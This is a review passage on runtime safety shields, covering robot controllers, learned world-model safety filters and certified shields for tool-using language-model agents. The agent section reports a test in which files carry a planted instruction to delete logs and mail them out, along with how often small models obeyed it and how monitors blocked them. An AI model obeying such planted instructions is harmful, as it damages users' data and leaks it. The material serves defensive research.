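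### How much caution DISC removes

Bao and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to choose a path around a moving obstacle. In 8% of runs, the obstacle swerved sideways, which made the forecast badly wrong but often did not endanger the paths available to the vehicle. The ordinary methods widened their margins for these errors anyway. When the allowed failure rate was 1%, both ordinary methods found no acceptable path, while DISC still found some.

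That comparison used a weak safety rule, which set a minimum average squared distance from the obstacle over ten steps. A path can satisfy this rule even if it hits the obstacle at one step, provided it stays far enough away at the other nine. Under a stricter rule based on the smallest distance, one of the two ordinary methods never found a path, even with an allowed failure rate of 10%. DISC found paths more often than the other ordinary method, and its paths needed less steering effort.

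In another of their tests, an object detector marks up to 100 boxes in a photograph, and the program must keep enough of them to cover a given object. With an allowed failure rate of 10%, the ordinary method kept 83 boxes on average and succeeded 95.2% of the time, while DISC kept 12 and succeeded 90.0% of the time.

The extra freedom therefore comes with more failures. An ordinary margin often has a failure rate below its stated rate because it also guards against harmless errors. DISC removes this extra safety. If no two past cases have the same score, a system calibrated on 500 cases with a 90% target will be safe with a probability between 90% and 90.2%. An engineer who was relying on the extra safety would have to set a higher target.

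Calculating V can also be difficult, because the program must check every action in a set that may be infinite. For the moving obstacle, Bao and colleagues divided the possible manoeuvres into small boxes and used an upper bound on V. This preserves the guarantee but loses some of the extra freedom. Unlike SPARC, DISC assumes that the outcome does not depend on the action chosen, so it would not cover a pedestrian who reacts to the car.

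### Separating the score from the shield

A margin can also be combined with a score. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) designed a controller for several types of robot. A learned score ranks the candidate actions, but a separate shield determines which ones the robot may carry out.

The score comes from a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of network that predicts a compressed description of future camera images instead of the images themselves. For each candidate, it estimates progress on the task and the probabilities of a collision, of getting stuck and of failing the task. The cost is

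J = −λₚ × progress + λ_c × P(collision) + λₛ × P(stuck) + λ_f × P(failure) + λᵤ × u + λ_ctrl × effort,

where the λs are weights and u measures how uncertain the prediction is. The program estimates u from how far several versions of the prediction disagree. The last term penalises jerky movements, effort and departures from the planned path.

In the experiments, λ_c was 0.5 and λᵤ was 0.3. Suppose two candidates differ only in estimated collision risk and uncertainty. The first has a risk of 5% and an uncertainty of 0.4, which add 0.025 + 0.12 = 0.145 to its cost. The second has a risk of 20% and an uncertainty of 0.05, which add 0.1 + 0.015 = 0.115, so it ranks higher. The uncertainty penalty makes the robot choose a known moderate risk over a low estimate that may be wrong. Progress can also offset risk; if λₚ were 1, an extra 0.1 of progress would cancel out 20 percentage points of collision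 risk.

A very large collision weight would not solve this problem. If the weight is 1,000 and the network wrongly gives a collision a probability of one in 100,000, that collision adds only 0.01 to the cost. Zhong and colleagues argue that no finite penalty can stop a sufficiently wrong model from ranking an unsafe action first, so they keep the shield outside the sum.

One control step proceeds in this order:

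1. The network encodes the camera images.
2. Other programs propose up to 16 short action sequences, and a quick check discards those that are obviously impossible, such as ones that would exceed a joint's range.
3. The network predicts the outcome of each remaining candidate, and the program calculates J.
4. The shield checks every candidate against a fixed model of the robot and a map of occupied space.
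5. The robot begins the candidate with the lowest J among those that passed, then repeats the process.

If no candidate passes, the robot stops. If stopping isn't enough, it tries backing up to an earlier state, then looking for new candidates, then calling a human operator.

Applying the shield before the score would select the same action, because a good score cannot restore a candidate that the shield has rejected. The shield has no learned components. It checks for collisions, instability, steep slopes and forbidden areas, among other things. It also requires that the robot can still brake safely after the part of the sequence it is about to carry out, the same kind of test as in model predictive shielding.

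### What the tests of the combined design measured

Zhong and colleagues ran 600 episodes of each version in LIBERO, a simulator for robot manipulation tasks.

| Version | Task success | Collision | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no checks | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Score only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Score and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |
| Random choice, with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% |

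The shield provided most of the safety, cutting the collision rate from 18% to 4% by itself. Adding the score lowered it to 3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The score mainly made the robot more useful. Adding it to the shield raised the success rate by seven percentage points, a statistically significant gain, and the robot got stuck about half as often. The success rate was also three points higher with both than with the score alone, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is not significant.

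Some robots collided even with the shield on. The shield formally guarantees only that every action the robot carries out has passed its checks, and those checks can miss a hazard that is absent from the model or the map. These failures were more common when the robot chose randomly among approved actions, so choosing by a good score can still reduce the risks that the shield misses.

The network's collision warnings are harder to assess. Zhong and colleagues report that it missed 14% of collisions, compared with 21% for a similar network without their additions. They set each method's alarm threshold to catch 90% of collisions on one dataset, then measured the misses on another. If the two datasets were alike, every method should have missed about 10%, even one that guessed at random. But the random method missed 88%. A difference between the datasets can hardly explain that, so the reported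 miss rates deserve little weight.

In timing tests on a processor that a robot could carry, a complete decision typically took 590 milliseconds, while the shield took 14. The design therefore lets the robot act without waiting for the ranking. If the latest ranking is too old, the robot uses an unranked proposal that has passed the shield. This proposal may be less useful, but it has to meet the same safety conditions.

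None of these tests used a physical robot. Zhong and colleagues also have not yet compared different types of robot or run their planned test of whether the score picks better actions from recorded data. They propose sharing one prediction network among all robots and giving each its own shield, so that adding a new type should require only a description of the machine and a verified way to stop it, without retraining.

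## Robots that predict with learned world models

Zhong and colleagues' shield checked each action against a fixed model of the robot and a map of occupied space, without using learned predictions. This works for collisions, but some failures are hard to describe in such a model. For example, whether a robot spills sweets when lifting an open bag depends on how stiff the bag is, where the gripper holds it and how the sweets slide over one another. There are no good equations for this, but a spill is easy to recognize in a photograph. Several research groups have therefore trained networks to predict how a scene will change, and run the safety check inside the learned model.

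### What a world model does

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change in response to an action. Its encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state. The encoder also takes in the previous latent state, so the new one can include information about things that have moved out of view. The transition model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Applying it repeatedly gives a trajectory without any further observations.

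A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, while the latent state in one of the experiments below has 544. The encoder's training determines what it leaves out. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues note that some world models predict only what a task requires, such as rewards. Such a model may give the same latent state to two situations that differ in a way that matters for safety. For example, a model can predict a robot's reward for reaching a shelf without representing a glass vase beside the robot's path. Models that predict full images keep more detail, but a realistic image can still show a physically wrong outcome.

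### Imagined trajectories as a shield

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes a shield for reinforcement learning agents. The shield uses a world model that the agent learns from its own experience, so nobody has to write a model of the environment in advance, as ordinary shields require. An extra network, trained on records of when the agent broke a safety rule, labels each latent state as safe or unsafe.

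Before each action, the shield works as follows:

1. The world model predicts the result of the proposed action, then of a few further actions chosen by the program's own policy with small random changes. He and colleagues describe the result as an imagined trajectory.
2. The shield repeats this 10 or 20 times. The trajectories differ because the transition model includes randomness.
3. If the share of trajectories containing an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until it finds one with a safe trajectory. If none passes, it picks an action at random.

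Sampling a small number of trajectories gives only a rough estimate of an action's risk. He and colleagues list settings of 10 trajectories and a 15% threshold for their driving task, so the shield blocks an action when two or more trajectories are unsafe. If an action has a 30% chance of breaking the rule, then even with a perfect world model there is a 15% chance that at most one trajectory will be unsafe and the shield will allow the action.

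He and colleagues tested the shield in two simple simulations. In the first, the program moves around a grid for 500 steps, collecting targets and avoiding red squares. In the second, it has 20 steps to drive as close as possible to a cliff edge without going over, and the controls sometimes stick and repeat the previous command. They compared the shield with one that looked ahead by running the simulator itself. The table gives the average number of violations per episode after training.

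| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Shield that runs the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grid every time | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| New grid every time | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

On the grids, the latent shield prevented nearly 90% of violations, while shielding with access to the simulator prevented all of them. On the new grids, however, shielding with the simulator earned a reward of only 1,938 per episode, compared with 8,084 for the latent shield.

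The latent shield gave much less protection during training, because the labelling network has to see violations before it can predict them. On the new grids, the program broke the rule 14,018 times while learning with the shield and 15,309 times without it. Switching the shield on too early can also stop the learning altogether. If the network initially labels every state unsafe, the shield keeps the program away from the states that would correct the labels. He and colleagues therefore left the shield off for the first 10 episodes on the grid and the first 60 at the cliff. The car can drive off the cliff during those episodes, which is acceptable only in simulation.

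### How many trajectories are enough

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify two further weaknesses. The random changes to the actions make the predicted trajectories more dangerous than the real ones, so the shield blocks too many actions. The horizon is short, at about 15 steps. They illustrate the second problem with a conveyor belt that ends in a pool of acid. A robot on the belt cannot get off. If the ride takes longer than the horizon, no predicted trajectory reaches the acid, and the shield lets the robot step on.

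Approximate model-based shielding adds a safety critic, a network that estimates the penalty for violations beyond the horizon. Later violations count for less. If each step reduces the penalty by 1% and the acid is 30 steps beyond the horizon, the correct estimate is 0.99³⁰, or about 74% of the full penalty. The shield adds this estimate to the penalty predicted along the trajectory, so the total for stepping onto the belt is now high. A learned backup policy takes over when the estimated probability of staying safe is too low.

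The critic estimates future cost under the program's current policy, so it may give a high cost to a state from which a better policy could still escape. It learns from trajectories that the world model predicts, so its estimate for the belt can be right only if the model has learned where the belt leads.

Goodall and Belardinelli also calculated how many trajectories the shield must sample. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability, and δ the acceptable chance of a larger error. If the shield could sample from the true dynamics, it would need

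m ≥ (1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

trajectories. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, this is 200 × ln 200, or about 1,060. A tenfold improvement in accuracy would require a hundred times as many. By the same formula, 20 trajectories guarantee an error of at most about 30 percentage points with 95% confidence.

For a learned model, the requirement rises to

m ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ),

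which gives about 4,240 trajectories in the same example. The model must also be accurate. In every state, the probability it gives to any next event may differ from the true one by at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps in a trajectory. With ε = 0.05 and 15 steps, the limit is a third of a percentage point. If the robot really has a 2% chance of slipping in the next step, the model's figure has to be between about 1.7% and 2.3%. More samples cannot compensate for a model that misses this target, and checking the target directly would require the true probabilities. Goodall and Belardinelli applied the method to Atari games and to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

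### A proven bound without sampling

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use a Gaussian process to predict the change in each state quantity and the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then uses a formula instead of sampling to calculate, for each future step, a region that should contain the true state with a chosen probability.

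The program uses these regions for the same kind of check as in model predictive shielding, except that the fixed backup only has to succeed with high enough probability. Only actions on the real system have to pass this check, so the learning program can try any action inside the model.

Each step has its own allowance for failure, and the proof adds these up. If the allowances total ε, the system stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − ε. To keep the risk of a 1,000-step run to at most 1%, each step could have an allowance of 0.001%. By contrast, some probabilistic shields apply the same threshold at every step without limiting the total risk. Verifying such small risks by sampling would be slow, since about 460,000 trajectories would all have to be safe to establish a risk below 0.001% with 99% confidence.

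The proof has demanding assumptions. Engineers must supply the backup, a simple linear controller, and a region in which it keeps the system safe despite all permitted disturbances. Establishing that region requires prior knowledge of the system, which is awkward for a method meant for unknown dynamics. The system must also start in that region. The size of the sensor noise and the bounds on the disturbances must be known, and the dynamics must be smooth enough for the Gaussian process to give reliable error estimates. Those estimates can be wrong when data are scarce, as Fisac and colleagues found when 10 seconds of flight data made their drone's safe region too large.

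Goodall and Belardinelli report that their method had no violations on a suite of control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and earned more reward than a range of other safe learning methods. The state in these tasks is a short list of measured quantities. A robot that works from camera images has no such list, and it usually has no backup that anyone has proved safe.

### A safety value function for camera images

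Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained both the backup policy and the safety check inside a world model. Their latent safety filter estimates a safety value for each latent state. Unlike the sampled trajectories in latent shielding, this value depends on the best available actions, so it can distinguish states where failure is unavoidable from states that the current policy merely handles badly.

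The calculation needs a measure of how far each state is from failure. Spills have no obvious measure of this kind, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier that returns a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. People only had to label recorded images. The program then applied the discounted value recursion used in other learned reachability filters, with the world model supplying the next states. It started each predicted trajectory from a recorded observation, and in the first experiment it stopped after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. Because the filter trained on predicted trajectories, it could learn to avoid failures without the robot causing any new ones.

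If the transition model is random, the recursion averages the values of the possible next states rather than taking the worst. Good outcomes can therefore outweigh a small chance of disaster, as they can in the Delft tile score. Nakamura and colleagues note that engineers could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead.

They first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and must steer around an obstacle. This task is simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. The filter, which received images and the car's heading, mistook 1.4% of the unsafe states for safe ones. A similar network that received the car's exact position mistook 5%. The image-based filter was slightly more cautious, and its safe policy avoided the obstacle from 96% of the starting states tested, compared with 98.4% for the other network.

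Leaving right turns out of the world model's training data made the filter too cautious. It marked states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

### Falling blocks and spilled sweets

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a green block standing between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the problem only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The safety value had become negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

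Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with SQRL, a method that estimates the probability of failure and blocks actions for which it exceeds a fixed limit. Both methods used the same world model and classifier. The table shows the results of 50 runs of each method.

| Controller | Success | A red block fell | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 10% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
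| SQRL, risk limit 5% | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's risk limit made the robot almost useless and prevented few additional failures. The latent filter did better on both counts, but with so few runs, the difference between 36% and 20% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

The last experiment used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles sweets. The training data comprised 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers trained an unsafe controller to imitate people who lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed from the inside. With an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. A second controller, trained on safe lifts, performed equally well with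 and without the filter.

The same filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. In one case it intervened too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder gave the M&M's bags latent states similar to those of the Skittles bags, but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

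### Safe predictions for unfamiliar situations

A world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome because its training data lacks examples of the dangerous one. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) demonstrated this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* with a simulated car that had to avoid two regions. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of them. When given actions that would take the car into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A safety value function trained on such predictions will treat driving into the region as harmless.

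The model tends to predict a latent state that resembles its training data even when its input does not, so checking the predicted state for familiarity does not solve this. Seo and colleagues therefore measured the uncertainty of each step, given the current latent state and the proposed action. They trained an ensemble of 5 or 10 small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution. The networks start from different random weights, and their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere.

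Disagreement alone can be misleading if the outcome is naturally random. The method therefore uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

Suppose there are two networks and the latent state is a single number. With the version of entropy that Seo and colleagues chose, the formula gives these results.

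| Difference between the two means | Standard deviation of each prediction | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 |

In the first row, both networks predict the same wide range, so the outcome is random, but the ensemble reveals no gap in what the model has learned. In the last row, each network makes a precise prediction, but the predictions conflict, which suggests a lack of data.

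The ensemble is separate from the world model because copying the world model would take a lot of compute. Training several copies is also difficult because the latent states they must predict keep changing while the encoder learns.

### Turning uncertainty into a failure

The filter counts a step as unfamiliar when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Seo and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction, using recordings held out from the training data. For their real robot, they used 30 recordings and found, for each one, the uncertainty level that 90% of its steps stayed below. They took the 28th smallest of these levels as the threshold, following the usual rank formula for 90% confidence.

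There is therefore at least a 90% probability that a new recording of the same kind will have at least 90% of its steps below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often the filter misses unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations.

Next, the method treats every step above the threshold as a failure. If ℓ(z) is the classifier's output for latent state z, u the uncertainty and ε the threshold, the new distance from failure is

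min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the uncertainty is too high. The program computes the safety value function from this new distance. The robot then avoids unfamiliar states and also the states from which it could not help entering one. In the Delft tile score, enough good tiles can compensate for an uncertain one. Here nothing compensates for an unfamiliar step.

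Seo and colleagues tested the idea on the simulated car with 1,000 recordings of careful driving and varying numbers of recordings of random driving. With 50 recordings of random driving, the ordinary latent filter mistook 30% of unsafe states for safe ones, while the uncertainty-aware filter mistook 5%. With 500 or more, the two filters were equally accurate. Treating unfamiliar states as failures therefore helps most when examples of danger are scarce, as they usually are for real robots.

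### Pulling blocks from a stack

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The filters learned from 3,000 recordings, and the researchers tested each one from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
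| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Uncertainty-aware, simple variance of the ensemble | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Uncertainty-aware, epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter based on simple variance had the fewest failures, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues prefer the epistemic version, which failed slightly more often but completed far more runs. It still replaced more than a third of the robot's actions and failed in one of every five runs.

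The benefit also depended on the controller. When the robot used a policy that imitated successful demonstrations, the ordinary filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. The uncertainty-aware filter lowered it to 15% but left 28% of the runs unfinished.

Another of their tests compared an uncertainty penalty with a hard limit. They trained a policy from recorded data, subtracting half of the epistemic uncertainty from its reward at each step, and it failed in 63% of runs. Adding the uncertainty-aware filter, which had learned from the same recordings, cut the failure rate to 26%, with 33% of runs unfinished. With blocks of varying size, weight and friction, the filter cut failures from 95% to 36%. The researchers report only one penalty weight, so a larger one might have worked better. But the result fits Zhong and colleagues' argument for keeping the shield outside the summed score.

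### Playing Jenga

Seo and colleagues then had a real robot arm play Jenga, in which a player pulls a block from a tower and places it on top without knocking the tower over. They recorded 720 attempts, only 90 of which failed, so the data lacked most of the ways a tower can fall.

They compared the filters by replaying the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter, even though they had given it a higher threshold so that it would intervene earlier. It fell in 8% with the uncertainty-aware filter. With 50 replays, the true failure rate of the better filter could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The replays also test only whether a filter prevents a collapse, because a robot repeating bad actions would not finish the task anyway.

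The blocks were in nearly the same arrangement each time, and the filter does not work reliably on a different tower, though it can detect that the tower is unfamiliar. If the uncertainty of even the safe policy's action exceeds the threshold, an extended version of the filter stops the robot so that a person can take over. In tests, the robot carried on when the target block had a new colour and stopped when the scene looked very different. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for an arm beside a table, but an aircraft would need a different one.

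The ensemble can miss errors because all its networks learn from the same recordings and can make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. Their statistical guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar steps, not the safety of the robot as a whole.

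### Accurate predictions and safe behaviour

Wang and colleagues argue that a world model's accuracy is not enough to determine whether a system is safe, because an error becomes dangerous only through the decisions that follow from it. In their example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. If the latent state does not retain the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A short delay in the motors may then leave too little time to stop. Testing each part separately could miss this combination.

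The block-pulling experiments support the argument, since measuring only the world model's prediction error would have led to the wrong conclusion about the ordinary filter with both policies. With the imitating policy, the filter reduced the average error during a run from 89.8 to 70.7, yet the robot failed more often. With the other policy, the filter left the error almost unchanged, at 60.2 compared with 59.3, while failures fell from 41% to 30%.

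Wang and colleagues therefore call for measurements that connect a model's errors to the behaviour of the complete system and to its safety in operation. The experiments with sweets and wooden blocks tested complete systems, but over short runs at a fixed table. They also leave open what happens when a filter and a controller share the same mistake. In the simulation with red and green blocks, the controller chose its actions from the same latent states that the filter used to check them, so neither could have accounted for anything the encoder left out. Wang and colleagues warn that sharing representations and data in this way can make several parts fail together.

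The robots also stopped learning before the tests began. Nakamura and colleagues froze their world model before training the filter, and Seo and colleagues trained theirs on a fixed set of recordings. A robot that kept learning at work with the filter on would collect few examples of the situations that the filter blocks. If the filter wrongly blocked a harmless movement, the robot might never record the evidence needed to correct the mistake. In their grid simulation, He and colleagues solved this problem by temporarily switching the shield off, which would be hard to justify for a robot working near people.

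## Tool-using AI agents: predicting harm before a software action

An AI agent that works on a computer is a program built on a large language model. It receives a goal in plain language, chooses a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email, reads the result and chooses again until it has finished. It has no position or speed, and its surroundings are files, permissions, web pages and accounts. Some calls, such as wiring a payment or deleting a database, cannot be undone. Operators replace the language model every few months, so a safety argument that depends on one model soon goes out of date.

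Baheri and Wei (2026) developed a shield for tool-using agents in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The shield's guarantee holds for any language model it restricts, and its probabilities come from ordinary activity logs.

### Reducing a file system to a few facts

An agent's full situation includes every prompt, call and reply so far, which is too much for a table of states. Baheri and Wei replace it with a short list of true-or-false facts chosen by an engineer. In their simulated file system, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call.

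The engineer also defines the fatal states. In this example, the agent causes harm if it gains write access to the protected files before confirmation and then changes or deletes something, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends a message. The available actions are types of call: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and halt. Halting ends the run and hands control to a person.

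### Estimating probabilities from logs

For each state and action, the program counts how often each state came next in the logs. The usual error bounds for such counts assume a fixed number of records, but an agent's choices depend on earlier results. If an agent repeats a call until it fails, for example, the number of records depends on the outcomes. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n₀ for each state and action before looking at the logs and use exactly the first n₀ records.

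The engineer must also list the m states to which each call could lead. The differences between the true and estimated probabilities then add up to at most

β = √[ (2/n₀) × ln( (2ᵐ − 2) × R/δ ) ],

where R is the number of state–action pairs with an uncertain outcome and δ is the allowed chance that any of these bounds fails.

Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, and 20 of 1,000 recorded calls led to the harmful one. With R = 20 and δ = 5%, β is about 0.116. Half of β, or 5.8 percentage points of probability, could move from the harmless outcome to the harmful one, so the program treats the risk as up to 7.8% instead of 2%. With 100,000 records and the same 2% rate, the upper limit would be 2.6%.

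If the logs contain fewer than n₀ records, the program allows any probabilities. A call that no agent has made in a given state therefore counts as certain to cause harm if harm is among its listed outcomes. The logs have to cover normal work but don't need to contain accidents.

### The worst agent and the worst probabilities

The program works backwards from harm, as in reachability analysis. V₀ is 1 in every harmful state and 0 elsewhere. With j steps left,

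V_j(s) = max over permitted a of max over p of Σ p(s′) × V_{j−1}(s′),

where p ranges over all the probabilities within the error bound for that state and action. To find the worst p, the program moves up to β/2 of the probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones.

This formula takes the maximum over permitted calls, so it covers an agent that always picks the most dangerous one. Probabilistic shields often take the minimum instead, which gives the risk for the safest possible agent. With confidence 1 − δ, every agent behind the shield has at most a V_T chance of causing harm within T steps, where V_T is evaluated at the starting state. This bound covers the whole run and still holds if the operator changes the language model.

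### Forbidding one action at a time

The program starts by permitting every action. If the risk, V_T, is above the operator's limit, the program calculates how much the risk would fall if it forbade the most dangerous permitted action in each state that the worst agent would visit. It divides each reduction by the sum of a small constant and how often an agent doing the task normally would use that action in that state. It then forbids the action with the highest ratio and repeats the calculation until the risk is within the limit. If forbidding a single action would bring the risk within the limit, the program chooses that action over one with a higher ratio. It makes the goal unreachable only if it has no alternative.

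Suppose an agent is tidying a shared folder and is allowed to cause harm in at most 5% of runs. It reads one file, which is equally likely to be an old log, a draft or a customer record. Each kind of file allows one risky call, but the agent can always file it away harmlessly instead.

| Risky call | Worst-case chance of harm | Cut in total risk if forbidden | Cost | Cut per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
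| Delete the log | 15% | 5 points | 0.25 | 20 |
| Overwrite the draft | 12% | 4 points | 0.05 | 80 |
| Email the record | 9% | 3 points | 0.02 | 150 |

The total risk is 12%. Forbidding the initial read would eliminate it but prevent the agent from doing its job, so the program rejects that option. It first forbids emailing records, which lowers the risk to 9%. In the second round, forbidding either remaining call would meet the limit, and the program forbids overwriting drafts because that restricts the agent less. This lowers the risk to 5% and still lets the agent delete old logs, the risky call it uses most. If the program had made the largest cut in risk first, it would have forbidden deleting logs and still left a risk of 7%.

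The procedure always finds a shield that meets the limit, because halting is always permitted. In the worst case, the shield forbids every other action and the risk is zero. Baheri and Wei do not claim that the procedure finds the least restrictive shield.

### Tests of the certificate

Baheri and Wei first used a 49-cell grid with a hazard in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. With 12,000 logged runs and a limit of 10%, the certified risk was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They then repeated the procedure on 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified risk every time. This caution restricted the agent, since the shield forbade half of all state–action pairs, compared with a quarter if the program could have used the discarded records.

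The file-system experiment used a simpler procedure that ranks actions by risk alone. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never came near a hazard. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified a risk of zero and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The robust shield forbade about 4 of the 96 state–action pairs and prevented all harm. Forbidding every pair with fewer than ten records also prevented all harm, but it ruled out about 77 pairs.

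Finally, small language models from the Qwen2.5 family ran behind the same shield, which was not recalculated. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a planted instruction to delete logs and mail them out. The table gives results for the scripted agent and three of the language-model agents.

| Agent | Harmful runs, no shield | Harmful runs, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
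|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded runs across the seven agents tested caused harm. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. It did better with the shield because, when the shield blocked the call and the program prompted it again, it went back for the confirmation.

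### What the certificate assumes

The strongest assumption is that the chosen facts, together with the action, determine the probabilities of what happens next. If the rest of the history can still shift those probabilities by a total of η, the certified risk over T steps rises by up to Tη/2. For ten steps and η = 0.02, the increase is up to ten percentage points.

Logs can help show that a fact is missing from the list. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact about confirmation, they found with a statistical test that earlier history still mattered in four of the seven cases with enough data. Passing the test does not prove that the list is complete.

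The engineer's list of possible outcomes must also be complete, and the environment must respond the same way to every agent. Harm must be permanent, and halting must be safe. Halting is more likely to be safe for an assistant that edits documents than for one that is halfway through moving a database.

### Systems that forecast without a certificate

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the situation to a few facts and learns probabilities from logs, but it models how a particular agent tends to behave. It intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. The researchers tested it on a language-model agent doing chores in a simulated home.

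| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it choose again | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the harm because it stopped most of the work. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on safe runs of a driving simulator. The false alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 30%, 75% at 50% and 100% at 70%. The researchers learned each model from 30 runs, but their formal guarantee requires at least 185.

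Other systems use a language model to forecast consequences. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the proposed action and a set of written safety policies. The model describes the action's likely short-term and long-term consequences and lists the policies they would violate. A fixed rule converts this list into a risk score, and if the score is too high, the agent must use the forecast to choose again. On one benchmark of computer tasks, compliance with the policies rose from 87% to 99% and task success from 22% to 35%. In a separate test, the system wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. If such errors were independent, about 37% of safe ten-step runs would have at least one false alarm.

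SafePred did much worse when another group tested it. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that it caught 15% to 38% of unsafe runs on four benchmarks, with false alarms in 1% to 44% of safe runs. Their own system uses a small recurrent network to predict the next latent state and takes about 25 milliseconds per call. It caught 96.3% of unsafe runs with 3.7% false alarms on the benchmark that supplied its training data. On the other three, it caught 74% to 77%, with 10% to 29% false alarms.

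In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the general approach with four language models, each forecasting the results of its own actions. In office-style workflows, safety scores rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100 for all four agents when forecasts could block actions. Task completion fell for three of them, and the agents used 6.3 times as much text on average. In household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three.

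The forecasts were weaker further ahead. Their overall accuracy could be high even when they missed many dangerous actions, because most actions are safe. For one agent, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text. The agent's safety score rose by a further 3.5 points while completion fell by 10.5, so interrupting an agent can raise its safety score even when the feedback contains no forecast.

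### Can harm be a region of states?

The main objection to all these methods is that harm in software is hard to define as a set of states. A car has crashed if it touches the wall while moving, but whether an email does harm depends on what it contains, who receives it and what the sender has agreed to. Even a certified shield does not cover harms that the engineer failed to mark. Testing the logs for missing facts does not catch these omissions, because a list of facts can predict the next state perfectly even when a harmful state is labeled "safe".

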